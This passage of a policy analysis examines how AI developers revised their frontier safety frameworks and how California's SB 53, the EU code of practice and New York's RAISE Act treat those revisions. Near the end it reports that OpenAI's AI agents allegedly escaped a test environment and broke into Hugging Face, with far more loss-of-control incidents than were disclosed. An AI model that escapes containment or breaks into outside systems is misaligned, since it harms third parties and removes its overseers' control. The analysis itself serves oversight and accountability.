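Even then, the result would omit some of the most important biological revisions. Zhu's twelve pairs don't include the revisions in which Anthropic added its upper biological threshold (version 2.1), narrowed the range of insiders its security had to stop (2.2) and rewrote the upper threshold (3.3). Of the three, only version 2.1 mainly tightened obligations. Including them wouldn't obviously reverse the overall result, but each matters more than dozens of the edits counted.

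A Claude language model made the first pass at coding the 710 entries, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the entries individually, and later reexamined 249 entries for which repeated runs of the model had produced codes that differed from the existing ones. No other person coded the data independently.

Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50 commitments. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Alpha between each model's codes and Zhu's was at least 0.92 for whether a change was material and which way it went. It was only about 0.6 for whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The gap between 70% and 52% depends on this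 distinction, so it is much less certain than the finding that most changes were weakenings. The two models also found slightly fewer weakenings in the sample, 77% or 78% against Zhu's 85%.

Anthropic's models judged Anthropic's own promises, which may seem awkward, but there is no sign that they were lenient. The company's two revisions in the main count have a higher share of weakenings than average. Without Anthropic, the overall share falls from 75% to 67%.

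### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, what protections it applies and how it uses outside assessors, but the company chooses the thresholds.

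Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define this term. A developer can weaken its framework without permission or advance notice, and it doesn't have to list the individual changes. Read literally, the 30-day rule might let a developer revise its framework, release a model under the new terms, and publish those terms a few weeks later.

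SB 53 wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025, because the company published the new wording and its reasons before it activated the standard. But Greenblatt raised the possibility that Anthropic broke the earlier version while it was still in force. Under SB 53, a state lawyer could have investigated that and sought a fine if it was true.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is broader in some ways than the companies' own thresholds. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and both OpenAI and Anthropic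 have removed radiological and nuclear weapons from their thresholds.

SB 53 also sets a baseline for measuring risk. It excludes the risk from information that anyone can find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the law regulates. A company therefore can't dismiss a danger because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Anthropic's first RSP had the same rule. Unlike the fixed baselines of 2021 and 2023, SB 53's baseline rises as dangerous information accumulates on ordinary websites.

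When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may redact details for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Employees may report violations to the attorney general, and their company must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Such reports could matter more than publication, because an employee may know that the company skipped a promised biological test when no outsider could.

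Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The European and New York rules

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Each update must include a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, and signatories must send the update to the AI Office, the responsible EU regulator, within five business days. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025.

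This goes further than SB 53, because the regulator automatically receives each new version and can compare it with the last. The possible fines are also larger. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can, from August 2026, fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a signatory could probably satisfy the changelog requirement with the kind of vague entry that Zhu counts as partly announced.

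The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have applied regardless of what a company's framework promised, so rewriting the framework wouldn't have avoided it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's disclosure rules. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

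Zhu proposes that regulators require developers to list each material change and its direction, and suggests that a redline would be enough. A redline takes almost no effort to produce, so it is hard to object to, but it doesn't show the direction. For a biological threshold, the direction can be the hardest part to determine. If a company had to state whether a change raised or lowered the threshold, critics could test that claim against hypothetical models.

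The early evidence doesn't show that the duty to justify changes has made revisions clearer. Developers failed to properly announce 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before 2026, and 67% in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few, and too different from one another, to show that the law made revisions less clear. The law may also not cover some of the companies.

### Which document is binding?

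Anthropic now has two sets of thresholds. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and continues to publish its RSP separately. Anthropic promises in the compliance framework to provide a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. This closely follows the law, which does not require the changelog.

Anthropic tends to update the compliance document after the RSP. It revised the upper biological threshold in the RSP on May 26, 2026, and in the compliance document on June 8. It published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, so it seems to have assessed the model against the new threshold while its compliance document still contained the old one. This probably didn't change the result, because Anthropic thought its arguments for placing earlier models below the threshold worked under both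 definitions. But Zhu found that Anthropic no longer offered the three earlier versions of the compliance document on its website, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare the two definitions.

The RSP may be legally binding as well as the compliance document. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which seems to describe the RSP too. Anthropic could reply that it must comply with only one published framework and has chosen the compliance document. The question matters most for promises that appear only in the RSP. The requirement that the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve certain risk reports would be one, if Anthropic hasn't repeated it in the compliance document.

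In either case, SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy, the attorney general could challenge the claim without proving that the policy was the company's legal framework.

OpenAI would have more trouble separating its documents, because its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 addresses the new laws but still relies on the Preparedness Framework. A court would probably have to read both to understand what OpenAI had promised about biological weapons.

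### A reason to promise less

Making promises enforceable should make them more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. Suppose one developer promises that its filters will block 99% of dangerous biology questions in a confidential test, and another promises "adequate" filters. If the first blocks 98% and the second 80%, only the first has clearly broken its promise, even though its filters are much better. A law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum standard therefore favors the developer that made the vaguer promise.

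Microsoft is the clearest example of a company lowering a promise toward the legal minimum. It cut its discussions of the framework from twice a year to once, and explained in its changelog that it did so "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU code both require a review at least every twelve months. Microsoft could have kept the six-month schedule under either rule, so the change, though minor, shows that a company can treat a legal minimum as its target.

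Anthropic's security audits are a more ambiguous case. In version 2.2 of its RSP, the company expected independent experts to validate its analysis of threats, check a sample of its controls, and attack its systems. Zhu traced these commitments to the compliance document, where Anthropic wrote only that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new promise may be easier to enforce because it appears in the compliance document, but it commits Anthropic to less. Anthropic was also withdrawing other unilateral commitments at the time, for reasons unrelated to SB 53, so the law may not have caused this change.

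Zhu's totals don't show a general retreat after the law took effect. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 78% of the commitments they changed in revisions completed before 2026, and 72% in later revisions. DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. These figures don't show what companies would have promised without the law, and they combine companies the law covers with those it doesn't.

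A $1 million penalty is small compared with the months of sales a company could lose by delaying a model, so it gives the company little financial reason to keep an expensive promise or to avoid making one. The cost and embarrassment of a public lawsuit probably give it more reason to do either.

Lawmakers could make developers less tempted to weaken their commitments by giving every large developer the same minimum duties. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI proposed expanding SB 53's requirements. One critic told Fortune that the extra staff, committees and monitoring would slow smaller developers down and create a "moat" around established companies. That concern is reasonable for general paperwork but weaker for a duty triggered by dangerous biological capabilities, because a small company's model could be just as useful to an attacker.

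### Has anyone enforced a framework?

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and therefore California law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI hadn't yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the Preparedness Framework was the obvious document to hold it to. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the accusation isn't an enforcement action.

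California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, mainly under older laws. The case concerns an attack in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that passage doesn't name the Preparedness Framework.

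Bonta's case is largely that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but publicly disclosed only 27. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

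Bonta's choice of laws makes sense given the remedies. The unfair competition law has a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Either could cost a company of OpenAI's size far more than a $1 million fine. The same approach could apply to biological safeguards if a company told customers that its filters worked when it knew they didn't. It would be much harder to use against a company that openly weakened its framework and then followed the weaker version.

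No public enforcement action appears to rely on the wording of a biological threshold. Such a case would be difficult because the state would have to show that a model gave "significant" help, or that safeguards didn't "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The company would have chosen those words and would hold most of the evidence.

The duty to justify revisions would be much easier to enforce. xAI published a new version of its framework on June 30, 2026, and Zhu counted 44 material changes, including 24 that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. One of those 24 removed a numerical limit on how often xAI's models could give dishonest answers in a test and substituted a general standard of acceptable risk. Zhu found no changelog or other explanation. If SB 53's main duties apply to xAI and the company didn't publish a justification elsewhere, it missed the 30-day deadline, and the attorney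 general could establish that without evaluating a model.
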